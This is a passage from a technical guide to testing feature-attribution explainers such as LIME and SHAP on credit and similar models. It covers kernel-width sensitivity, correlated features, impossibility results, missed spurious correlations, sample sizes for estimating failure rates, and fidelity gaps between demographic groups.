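$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of the feature among samples inside the applicant's bin and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among those outside it. A feature that the model doesn't use has $a_j=0$ and correctly gets a coefficient of zero. But a feature that the model does use also gets zero if the two averages happen to be equal, and the averages depend on the width.

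Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the population, so that the bin just above the mean runs from 0 to about 0.67. The applicant's value is 0.5 and the model's slope is 10. The formula gives a coefficient of about 1.3 at a width of 1, zero at a width of 0.69, and about −1.1 at a width of 0.5. The last coefficient has the wrong sign, which can happen when the applicant's value lies in the half of its bin further from the population mean.

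Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect by simulation. Their model was $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients for the two used features were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained input does not generally shrink to zero as the number of samples grows. They found no principled way to choose the width and advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients.

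Their analysis weights samples by true distance, whereas LIME's standard software counts the features whose values fall outside the applicant's bin. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the standard software. For linear models, LIME's explanations are proportional to the model's coefficients and leave out unused features. For models that assign one value to each region of the data, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that may mislead. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that on smooth models LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each patch of the image. Agreement between the two methods on such a model is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

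A quick check is to rerun LIME at half and at double the kernel width. If a main feature drops out of an applicant's explanation or its weight changes sign, that applicant belongs in the test set.

### Features that move together

Suppose a model's score is $x_1$, which is 1 if the applicant has a salary and 0 otherwise. The application also includes $x_2$, which is 1 if an employer deducts the applicant's income tax. In this population $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and half the applicants have a 1 for both. The applicant in question has a 1 for both and scores 1.

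The Shapley values depend on how the explainer estimates the score when a feature is missing. The conditional method averages over people who match the applicant on the features that are present, and the marginal method averages over everyone.

| Features in place | Expected score, conditional | Expected score, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Salary only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax deduction only | 1 | 0.5 |
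| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Everyone with a tax deduction has a salary, so the conditional average in that row is 1. The marginal method combines the applicant's tax deduction with the salary of a random person, and half of people have no salary. Averaged over the two orders, the conditional method assigns 0.25 to each feature, while the marginal method assigns 0.5 to the salary and 0 to the tax deduction.

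People who favour the marginal values argue that, because the model never reads $x_2$, an explanation that credits it with a quarter of a point is wrong about how the model works. They also say that conditional values describe the population as much as the model.

The objection to the marginal values is that they depend on the model's outputs for people who do not exist. Nobody in this population has an employer deducting tax from a salary they don't receive, so the model had no such examples to learn from and its output for them is arbitrary. A lender could replace the model with $2x_1-x_2$ without changing any real applicant's score, but the marginal values would change to 1 and −0.5. With the model $x_2$, they would be 0 and 0.5. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 for all three models.

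Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this into a formal result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. In their example, the two features are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square, and the model gives one value to each cell of a grid. By changing only the cells off the diagonal, they could alter the model's SHAP values without changing its predictions on the data. They also note that the marginal method is the most used because it is much easier to estimate, and that it is built into the most popular SHAP software.

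The choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the question. If a regulator asks whether a lender's formula uses ethnicity as an input, the marginal values are more suitable, provided that the model behaves sensibly on inputs that mix features from different applicants. If the regulator asks whether ethnicity predicts the score, perhaps through the applicant's postcode, the conditional values will show the connection, but the marginal values can be zero. The applicant can't use either to decide what to change, since nobody in this population can gain a tax deduction without gaining a salary.

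Imperfect copies also cause the problem. If the tax deduction matches the salary 90% of the time, the conditional values are 0.30 and 0.20, and the feature the model never uses still gets two fifths of the credit. A tester can compute both kinds of value for the same applicants and examine those for whom the two differ most.

### Irrelevant features with large scores

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one even when the features are independent and the explainer computes the values exactly. They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

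Two features are enough to show the effect. A hypothetical model gives a score of 0.25 to every applicant with a mortgage. Applicants without one score 1 if their savings are high and 0 if they are low. The four combinations are equally common. The applicant whose score is being explained has a mortgage and low savings. Having a mortgage guarantees the score of 0.25, so the mortgage is relevant and the savings are not.

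The average score over all four combinations is 0.375. The expected score is 0.25 given only the mortgage and 0.125 given only the low savings. If the explainer adds the mortgage first, the expected score falls by 0.125, and adding the savings doesn't change it. If the explainer adds the savings first, the expected score falls by 0.25, and adding the mortgage then raises it by 0.125. The mortgage's average credit is therefore zero, and the savings get −0.125. An applicant who saved more because of this explanation would still score 0.25.

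Defenders of SHAP can reply that the calculation correctly measures how the expected score changes as information about the applicant arrives, and that low savings do count against the applicant as long as the mortgage is unknown. The logical definition has a weakness too. A feature counts as relevant even if it could change the output only for a single input that would never occur in practice, so nearly every feature of a complicated model may be relevant.

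Another reply is that the example is unusual. The mortgage received an attribution of zero because having one lowers the score of people with high savings and raises the score of people with low savings, and the two effects cancelled. In a two-feature model of this form, the irrelevant feature can outrank the relevant one only if the relevant feature raises some people's scores and lowers others'. Many lenders would not accept such a model. But this reply doesn't help a tester whose model has dozens of features and is allowed to use them in this way.

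Another option is to keep Shapley's averaging but change what the explainer averages. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 when they don't, the mortgage gets a credit of 1 and the savings get 0. However, checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception, which is very hard for a large neural network.

The tester should look for applicants with one value that overrides the others, such as a recent bankruptcy. For these applicants, changing any other feature may have no effect on the model's output, however much importance the explainer assigned to it.

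### What no attribution of a certain kind can tell you

The mortgage example is one case of a general limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone who sees only an attribution can tell how the model would respond to a small change in one feature. For example, a mortgage applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help.

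Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

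Two models that use only income show why completeness is a problem. Both give a score of 0.20 at zero income and 0.50 at £30,000, but around £30,000 the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls. With zero income as the reference input, any complete method gives income a credit of 0.30 in both models. An applicant who sees both the credit and the score still can't tell whether earning more would help, because the two models give the same values for each.

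The general proof is similar. It starts from any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen value for the credit. It then uses a model that depends on only one feature and behaves as required near the applicant. By linearity and completeness, that feature's credit is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the reference inputs. Changing the model far from the applicant changes that average, so the credit can take any value without affecting the model's behaviour nearby.

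To make "can't tell" precise, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone running a statistical test between two descriptions of the model, for example that the score rises with income and that it falls. The test's specificity is its chance of keeping the first description when it is true, for the model on which this chance is lowest. Its sensitivity is its chance of rejecting the first description when the second is true, again for the least favourable model. A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its output,

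$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the reader cares about. A single training example outside that range is enough. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any relevant behaviour near the applicant with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

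The result concerns the worst model in that set, so it does not mean that SHAP gives the wrong direction half the time for the model a lender actually uses. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they state that for a simple family of models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the credit's sign at $x=1$ doesn't match the true direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Their only stated condition on the reference inputs is that the average of $x^n$ lies between one half and one, which isn't enough to guarantee this. The claim holds if the reference inputs also average zero, but with a single reference input at 0.8 and $n=2$, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

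The second piece of evidence is an experiment, and it is more convincing. It used eight standard data sets, some tabular and some of images, with ten neural networks trained on each. For 20 test cases per data set, one feature at a time was moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to test whether the attribution predicted if the average output was higher above the original value or below it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on the simpler tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The results were similar for changes ranging from 1% to 50% of the feature's range.

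People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on patients' measured survival. By the theorem, a zero attribution alone doesn't support that conclusion.

The theorem does not cover every case. If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify it correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Extra knowledge about the model also helps. For example, a lender that has forced its score never to fall as income rises has already ruled out the second of the two income models. Anyone who can run the model can also test a change directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can score 20 copies of the application with different incomes, which takes very little compute. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend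 deciding exactly what the reader needs to know, then querying the model repeatedly in this way.

### How much one explanation reveals about a model

Günther and colleagues ask more generally when an explanation is informative. They represent what the reader already knows as a set of models that might be the true one. The reader learns the prediction for one input, which rules out some of the models, and then learns the explanation, which may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it leaves a less flexible set of models than the prediction alone did. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best-fitting model in a set matches random positive and negative labels.

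By this definition, an explanation can be true but uninformative. For example, if a model is almost a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at one point correctly describes the side of a ripple but gives no information about the line. The table shows their main results. In the third and fourth rows, an anchor is a rule such as "income above £50,000 and no past defaults", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

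| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP, marginal | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with no exceptions | | a decision tree of any depth |
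| Some changed input with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

An anchor without exceptions and a nearest counterfactual remain informative about complex models because both describe the model's decisions across a whole region of inputs. For example, if we know the nearest refused application to an approved one, we know that every closer application is approved. Practical counterfactual searches, such as the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, find an input with a different decision but don't prove that it is the nearest, so their results are much less informative.

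Günther and colleagues conclude that readers can't deduce anything tangible from an explanation unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. They find it hard to imagine that current explainers would be appropriate for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act.

That verdict is too strong to apply to every use. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is accurate on models that are sums of one-feature functions, yet is not informative if those functions can be trees of any depth. In that case, the explanation is correct about this applicant but provides too little information about other applicants to count as informative. They anticipate this objection and answer that an explanation of only a single input is nearly impossible to judge. This is a fair point about auditing an explainer, but an applicant may still learn something useful from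 a correct statement about one decision. Their definition also requires only that flexibility fall by some amount, however small, so an "informative" explanation may reveal very little.

Explanations deserve least trust where the model changes fastest. Deep trees with very small leaves are a good place for testers to look for failures. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative again if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes within a stated distance, and if the model's gradients are also limited in size.

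### Signals the tester has not thought of

In the tests described so far, the tester knew which feature to check. But developers often want an explainer to reveal that a model relies on something nobody suspected. The wolf and husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues seemed to show that this works. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested it more systematically in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

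Researchers took X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs, and planted a false clue in the training images of one class. The clue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted a tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the clue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They classed the model as spurious if the clue moved more than 85% of these images into the class it had been planted in, and as normal if no clue moved more than 10%.

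They then compared explanations using a similarity score, where 1 means the images are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The table gives the results for plain gradients and the hospital tag.

| What they compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image: its explanation and one that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
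| Normal model, tagged image: its explanation and one that highlights only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Untagged image: the spurious model's explanation and the normal model's | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The explanations highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as much when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more when the model ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model used it. Reliance on the blurred background was even harder to detect, and no attribution method revealed it reliably.

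Adebayo and colleagues meant the last row to represent a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one. They conclude that the explanations would not alert this developer. The numbers alone don't prove that, because values around 0.37 mean the two models' explanations looked rather different. The stronger argument is that a developer normally has just one model, with no normal copy to compare it with, and nothing in an explanation of an untagged image can point to a tag.

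They also tested two other kinds of explainer. One, TCAV, measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user defines through examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user thought to test for them, but it missed the blur even when the user tested for it. The other ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It helped only if the user knew what to look for and chose an image that contained the clue.

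In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned which false clues to watch for. When the model relied on such clues, the median rating without an explanation was 4. Among people who had not been warned, it was 3 with an explanation, whichever of the three explainers they saw. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been warned and were using TCAV.

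This is compatible with the wolf study, because snow is easy to see and some of the photographs the students looked at contained it. Explanations can confirm a suspicion about something visible, but they are poor at raising one. All of this evidence comes from images, though, and a false clue is easier to spot in a table of 20 named features.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, ask whether explainers credit features merely because they correlate with the output, a fault they call explanatory inversion. They train a model first and add a false clue only at test time, when the model can no longer learn from it. In their tabular test, the outcome depends on two of six features, and they overwrite one of the other four with a noisy copy of the outcome. In images they add a bright pixel to one class, and in text they insert the word "peach" into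 most sentences of one class.

Their inversion score combines $R$, the correlation between changes in the credits and changes in the output, with $F$, a measure of faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

Scores range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On the tabular data, scores rose from 0.22–0.28 before the change to 0.38–0.45 after it. On the text data, SHAP's score rose from 0.61 to 0.71, but LIME's hardly changed.

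These figures are weak evidence about explainers. The useless features were in the training data, and a trained network's output usually depends at least slightly on such features. When Tan and colleagues overwrite one with values unlike those the model saw in training, the output may change, and an explainer that gives the feature some credit would then be right. The faithfulness measure also can't exceed the largest effect of removing any single feature. For the lender's applicant with £30,000 and nine years of history, that limit is 0.30, so even a perfect explanation would score badly. Tan and colleagues also define $R$ so that a higher value means less inversion, but their formula treats a higher value as more inversion.

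One proposed correction shrinks a feature's credit if moving the feature slightly changes the credit a lot but leaves the prediction the same. The correction reduced the increase in inversion by 1.8 percentage points on average, but for LIME the increase got larger in three of five settings.

The idea behind the test is still useful, and a tester can make it cleaner by adding a column to the application data that copies the model's score with some noise, then using code to delete the column before the data reach the model. The model can't use the column, so an explanation of how the model works should give it no credit. Exact marginal SHAP values for the column will be zero, but conditional SHAP values will not, for the same reason that the tax deduction received 0.25.

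### Which inputs to oversample

Choosing more of the difficult cases makes failures look more common than they are among applicants, so the tester needs to record how common each type is. If a type makes up 5% of applicants and half the test set, each of its cases should count for a tenth in any estimate of the overall failure rate, and each of the others for 1.9. A random sample should stay in the test as well, since some failures will have causes that nobody has listed. The types worth adding are:

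- applicants near a bend or a threshold in the model, whom the tester can find by rerunning the explainer at half and double the width and looking for features that vanish or change sign;
- applicants whose values lie close to the edge of one of LIME's bins;
- applicants for whom conditional and marginal Shapley values differ most, and those with rare combinations of features that usually move together, such as a high income and no tax record;
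- applicants with one overriding value, such as a recent bankruptcy, and applicants for whom two features matter only in combination, because a credit notice then has to divide one effect between two reasons;
- applicants whose credit for a feature is near zero or has the opposite sign to the change in score when the tester moves that feature by 10% of its range;
- applicants in regions where the model changes quickly, such as the smallest leaves of a deep tree;
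- pairs of applications that differ only in something that should not matter, such as a branch code, the version of the form or a marker for missing data.

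## Measuring the worst explanations in a sample of people

To estimate how many people will receive a bad explanation, a tester needs a random sample of the people who will be given one. Hand-picked difficult cases show only how an explainer can fail. A lender would normally draw the sample from recently refused applicants. The tester runs the explainer with the settings that will be used for customers and computes the error in each person's explanation under the written criterion, counting a missing explanation as a failure if it is one under the criterion.

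The tester then reports the whole distribution of errors. For an invented sample of 1,000 refused applicants, the median error might be 0.01, the 95th percentile 0.06, the 99th percentile 0.25 and the largest error 0.55. The tail error, averaged over the 50 largest errors, might be 0.16, while the average over all 1,000 applicants would be about 0.02. The tester should report the same figures for every subgroup named in the criterion.

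### What a sample can establish

Suppose a tester checks $n$ random applicants and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a sample with no failures would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| People tested | Failures found | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
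|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 1.4% |

Both samples with failures have an observed rate of 1%, but neither shows that the true rate is 1% or less. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 people with no failures, or 473 people with at most one failure. Even an explainer with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-person test, so a lender that expects a few failures should plan a larger sample.

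The same reasoning works for errors measured on a scale. With 300 cases, we can be 95% confident that the largest error in the sample is at least as high as the population's 99th percentile. This limit is often far too high, because it depends on one person. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calculates how many cases a tester needs in order to use a less extreme value. With 1,049 cases, the sixth-largest error is enough. For the population's 95th percentile, the tester needs 59 cases to use the largest error, or 1,282 to use the sample's 96th percentile.

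A sample of this kind can't limit how large the worst error in the population might be. If the lender refuses 50,000 people a year, a clean sample of 300 is still consistent with about 500 failures, and any of them could have the maximum error. The tail error has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1 and a sample of 300 has a tail error of 0.10. If 1% of the population have an error of 1 and the sample missed them all, they make up a fifth of the worst 5%, and the true tail error is roughly 0.28.

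### Sampling small groups separately

Suppose one refused applicant in ten is self-employed. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and even if the tester finds no failures among those 30, the failure rate for the group could still be as high as about 9.5%. The lender's draft criterion set a limit of 1% for this group. To check that limit by random sampling alone, the tester would need nearly 3,000 refused applicants.

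Stratified sampling requires a smaller sample. The tester divides the population into groups and draws a chosen number of people at random from each. Suppose the tester draws 300 self-employed applicants and 300 others, and finds 15 failures (5%) in the first group and three (1%) in the second. Weighting each group by its share of all refused applicants gives an overall failure rate of $0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.4\%$. The unweighted rate, 18 in 600 or 3%, is too high. Percentiles and tail errors need the same weights.

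Oversampling the self-employed makes the overall figure slightly less precise. Its standard error is 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for a simple random sample of 600. But the standard error for the self-employed falls from 2.8 points to 1.3, because the sample includes 300 of them instead of about 60.

### Why searching many subgroups produces false alarms

Testing every group to find which ones get poor explanations can produce many false alarms. Two sexes, four age bands, three kinds of employment and ten regions make 240 combinations. Even if the explainer worked equally well for every group, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 12 of them.

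Small groups make this worse. If 50 subgroups of 20 people all have a true failure rate of 5%, about 18 of them will show no failures, and there is a 55% chance that at least one will show four or more, an observed rate of 20% or higher. The worst subgroup in a search nearly always looks worse than it is, because the tester picked it for its bad result.

The remedy is to check any group the search flags on people whose results were not used in the search. If self-employed women in one region appear to get poor explanations in the first sample, the tester draws a new sample from that group and tests only that claim. When new data are unavailable, the tester can divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This prevents most false alarms, but it also misses real problems in small groups. Groups named in the criterion before the test need no second sample, provided there are only a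 few.

### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) carried out the most detailed audit of explanations by group in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They used four public data sets, covering incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending by defendants. On each, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, leaving out the attribute that defined the groups (sex or race). They kept a tenth of each data set for testing and repeated everything five times.

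They tested LIME, SHAP and two explainers that fit a single surrogate to the model's outputs for everyone. One uses a small decision tree, and the other uses a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

Fidelity here means agreement between the surrogate and the model on the person being explained. Balagopalan and colleagues measured it in several ways. Accuracy is the share of people for whom both give the same yes-or-no answer. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random person with a yes from the model than to a random person with a no. If $F$ is the overall fidelity, $F_j$ the fidelity for group $j$ and $G$ the number of groups, their two gap measures are

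$$\Delta = \max_j\,(F-F_j), \qquad \Delta^{\text{group}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{k<j}\big|F_k-F_j\big|$$

The table gives LIME's gaps on the neural networks, in percentage points. The left-hand measure is how far the group with the worst explanations falls below the average, and the right-hand measure is the average difference between two groups.

| Data set | People | Groups | Worst group below average, accuracy | Between groups, accuracy | Between groups, AUROC |
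|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48,842 | 2, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Law students | 20,427 | 5, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| Intensive care | 21,139 | 2, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | 2, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as gaps of up to 7% between subgroups, and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. These figures use different measures, as the 7% matches the AUROC gap for law students and the 21% is an accuracy figure. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 20.6 percentage points, on the income data.

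In the income data, accuracy was lowest for the larger group. Its accuracy was 6.9 points below the overall figure and 20.6 points below the other group's. Because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two, the group must make up about two thirds of the people, which in this data set means men. An auditor who checked only minority groups would have missed the problem.

LIME's AUROC gap on the income data was only 3 points, which suggests that it ranked men almost as well as women but put many men on the wrong side of the 0.5 cut-off. That is a serious error for a yes-or-no decision, but it might not matter for a ranking.

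Gaps were much smaller for logistic regression, at 3 points or less on every measure in the table. For the networks trained on the income and law student data, the surrogates fitted to everyone had smaller gaps than LIME. The accuracy gap between men and women on the income data was still 2.4 points for the additive model and 3.4 for the decision tree. Among the law students, the worst group was 13.5 points below average for the additive model and 11.5 for the tree.

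SHAP had no gaps because its credits always sum to the model's output, which guarantees agreement. The measure therefore can't detect the kinds of failure SHAP does have. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features in the explanation, as lenders often do, agreement was no longer guaranteed and gaps appeared. LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter.

### Judging a model's fairness from its surrogate

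An auditor who can't inspect a model may study a surrogate instead. If the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the surrogate approves 55% and 50%, the auditor sees a gap of 5 points when the real one is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the discrepancy between the two gaps always equals the difference between the groups' average signed errors. This follows from writing the surrogate's output as the model's output plus an error, averaging within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's. In the example, the average errors are −5 points for men and +10 for women, which differ by the same 15 points as the two gaps.

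Two groups can have similar average signed errors even when explanations are less accurate for one of them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the income network, LIME's average signed error differed by only 0.8 points between men and women, although accuracy differed by 20.6 points. LIME's scores there could have been reliable enough for an auditor interested in approval rates, but not for a man who wanted to understand his own result.

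### How far retraining helped

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to shrink the gaps by changing how the surrogates are fitted. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate, finds the altered copies that the surrogate gets wrong, and fits it again with more weight on those copies. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's group, which is useful because LIME's altered copies are not real people and have no group.

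On the neural networks, the AUROC gap shrank for three data sets and stayed the same for reoffending. Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases, and the improvement on the income data was significant only at the 10% level. For the decision trees, cases from smaller groups were repeated until all groups were the same size. This made little difference overall, but it considerably widened the gap on the logistic regression for intensive care.

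Making the model fairer seemed to work better. After the network that predicts whether law students pass was retrained to give more equal pass rates across races, the tree's accuracy gap fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the new network predicted a pass for more than 99% of students, so a surrogate that always predicts a pass would match it almost perfectly without explaining anything about it. The tree's AUROC gap was still 7 points.

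Removing information about group membership from the data also gave mixed results. Keeping only intensive care features that carried almost no information about sex reduced the accuracy gaps to 0.6 points or less, but the tree's AUROC gap reached 6.6 points. A smaller gap on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee better explanations for the worst-served group, so developers should check that group's fidelity directly.

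### Whether the gaps change decisions

To estimate the practical effect, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees a model's prediction that a law school applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation. They assumed that low-fidelity explanations are poor ones and gave the officer these chances of deciding correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
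|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Model is wrong | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Average fidelity was 85%, and the gap between that average and each sex's fidelity ranged from 0 to 15 points. At the widest gap, fidelity was 100% for one sex and 70% for the other. If the model is right 95% of the time, the table implies that the officer's decisions are about 0.8 percentage points less accurate for the sex with lower fidelity. This is consistent with the paper's estimate of more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants.

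That is a small effect for so large a gap in fidelity, and the evidence for it is weak. The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations because they seemed reasonable, and those choices determine the result. If the model were right less than about 52% of the time, poor explanations would improve decisions under the same figures, because they would make the officer doubt the model. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation depends on strong assumptions and that only studies of real decision-makers could confirm it. The simulation also covers only the officer's decisions, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant who follows wrong advice after a refusal.

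### Other measures and language models

Explanations can differ between groups in more than fidelity. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, also compared how much explanations changed when they added noise to the input (stability), how much they changed when the explainer ran again on the same input (consistency), and how many features they used (sparsity). They tested six explainers on German credit applications, students' grades and COMPAS, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset.

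Of the 162 comparisons, 30 showed a statistically significant difference between the groups. The rate was highest for integrated gradients, at a third of its comparisons, followed by SHAP at 30%. LIME's rate was 11%. The main fidelity measure is how far the prediction moves when noise is added to every feature outside the explanation's top five. Seven of the 11 significant differences on this measure occurred on neural networks.

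With 162 comparisons at the 5% level, chance alone would produce up to about eight significant differences. The thirty found are therefore unlikely all to be false alarms, but each is weak evidence on its own. Each comparison used five random splits of the data, which gave five averages per group. There are only 252 ways to divide ten numbers into two sets of five, so the smallest p-value the test can normally produce is 2/252, or 0.008. A correction for 162 comparisons would require 0.0003. The five splits also reuse the same people, so a difference that appears in all five could still be peculiar to that data set.

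Some of the differences between groups may not be faults. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group, which would make longer explanations for that group correct. For logistic regression, they counted how many of an explanation's top five features were also the five with the largest weights in the model. Those weights are the same for everyone, while SHAP multiplies each weight by how far the person's value is from the average. Two groups with different typical values can therefore get different scores on this check even if every SHAP value is exact.

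Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison on text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They applied six explainers to five small language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and scored the explanations on faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes in the input. Two of their data sets consist of sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and the model has to classify the gender. In another set of pairs, it has to detect stereotypes. They also converted the COMPAS records into short texts.

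Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female inputs. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation. Chance would account for only about 250 significant runs, so multiple testing can't explain this result. Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender sentences alone, and most of the differences remained. Because those sentences treat the genders identically, the team concludes that the explainers are mainly responsible.

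That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model trained on perfectly balanced data could still treat male and female sentences differently. When the task is to classify gender, comparing these sentences means comparing the model's two possible answers. A model could learn to look for female words and answer "male" when it finds none, and faithful explanations of the two answers would then differ too. Dhaini and colleagues also found that, for a given model, the faithfulness scores often favoured the same gender whichever explainer they used, which suggests that the difference comes from the model.

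COMPAS is a better guide to ordinary use because gender is only one of its several features. About 63% of the runs on COMPAS still showed a significant difference in sufficiency or comprehensiveness. These differences justify checking each group, but they don't identify the cause. To tell the two possible causes apart, a researcher could use a model whose reasons are known and that applies the same formula to both groups, then see whether the explainer's errors still differ between the groups.

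### When the population changes

Even a precise measurement applies only to the population that supplied the sample. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem about what happens when that population shifts. It compares predictions based on an explanation with predictions based on the true relationship in the data. Suppose their average losses on the original population differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$, but in some region $A$ the explanation's loss is higher by at least $\delta$ on average. Now build a new population by taking a share $\lambda$ from region $A$ and the rest from the original population. The explanation's extra loss in the new population is then at least

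$$\lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

This holds because the share $\lambda$ of people from region $A$ contributes at least $\lambda\delta$ to the average extra loss, and the remaining people can offset that by at most $\varepsilon_0$.

The same arithmetic applies to a surrogate and the model it explains. Suppose a lender's explanations have an average error of 0.02 overall but 0.30 for gig workers, who are 2% of refused applicants. The lender then advertises through a delivery app, and the additional gig workers this attracts make up a tenth of all refused applicants. The average error rises to $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$, although neither the model nor the explainer has changed and the old test result was accurate when the lender obtained it.

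The necessary shift is modest, as Li describes it, only if the hidden error is large. With $\varepsilon_0=0.02$ and $\delta=0.30$, the theorem guarantees an extra loss of 0.05 only when $\lambda$ reaches 0.23. If $\delta$ were 0.90, a $\lambda$ of 0.08 would be enough. The theorem also assumes that a region of large error exists. An explainer with the same error of 0.05 for everybody has no such region, so no shift among the same kinds of people can increase its average error.

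Li proposes combining many explanations that fit the data about equally well. This may reduce the errors in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that, because it also applies to any combined explanation that is wrong in some region.

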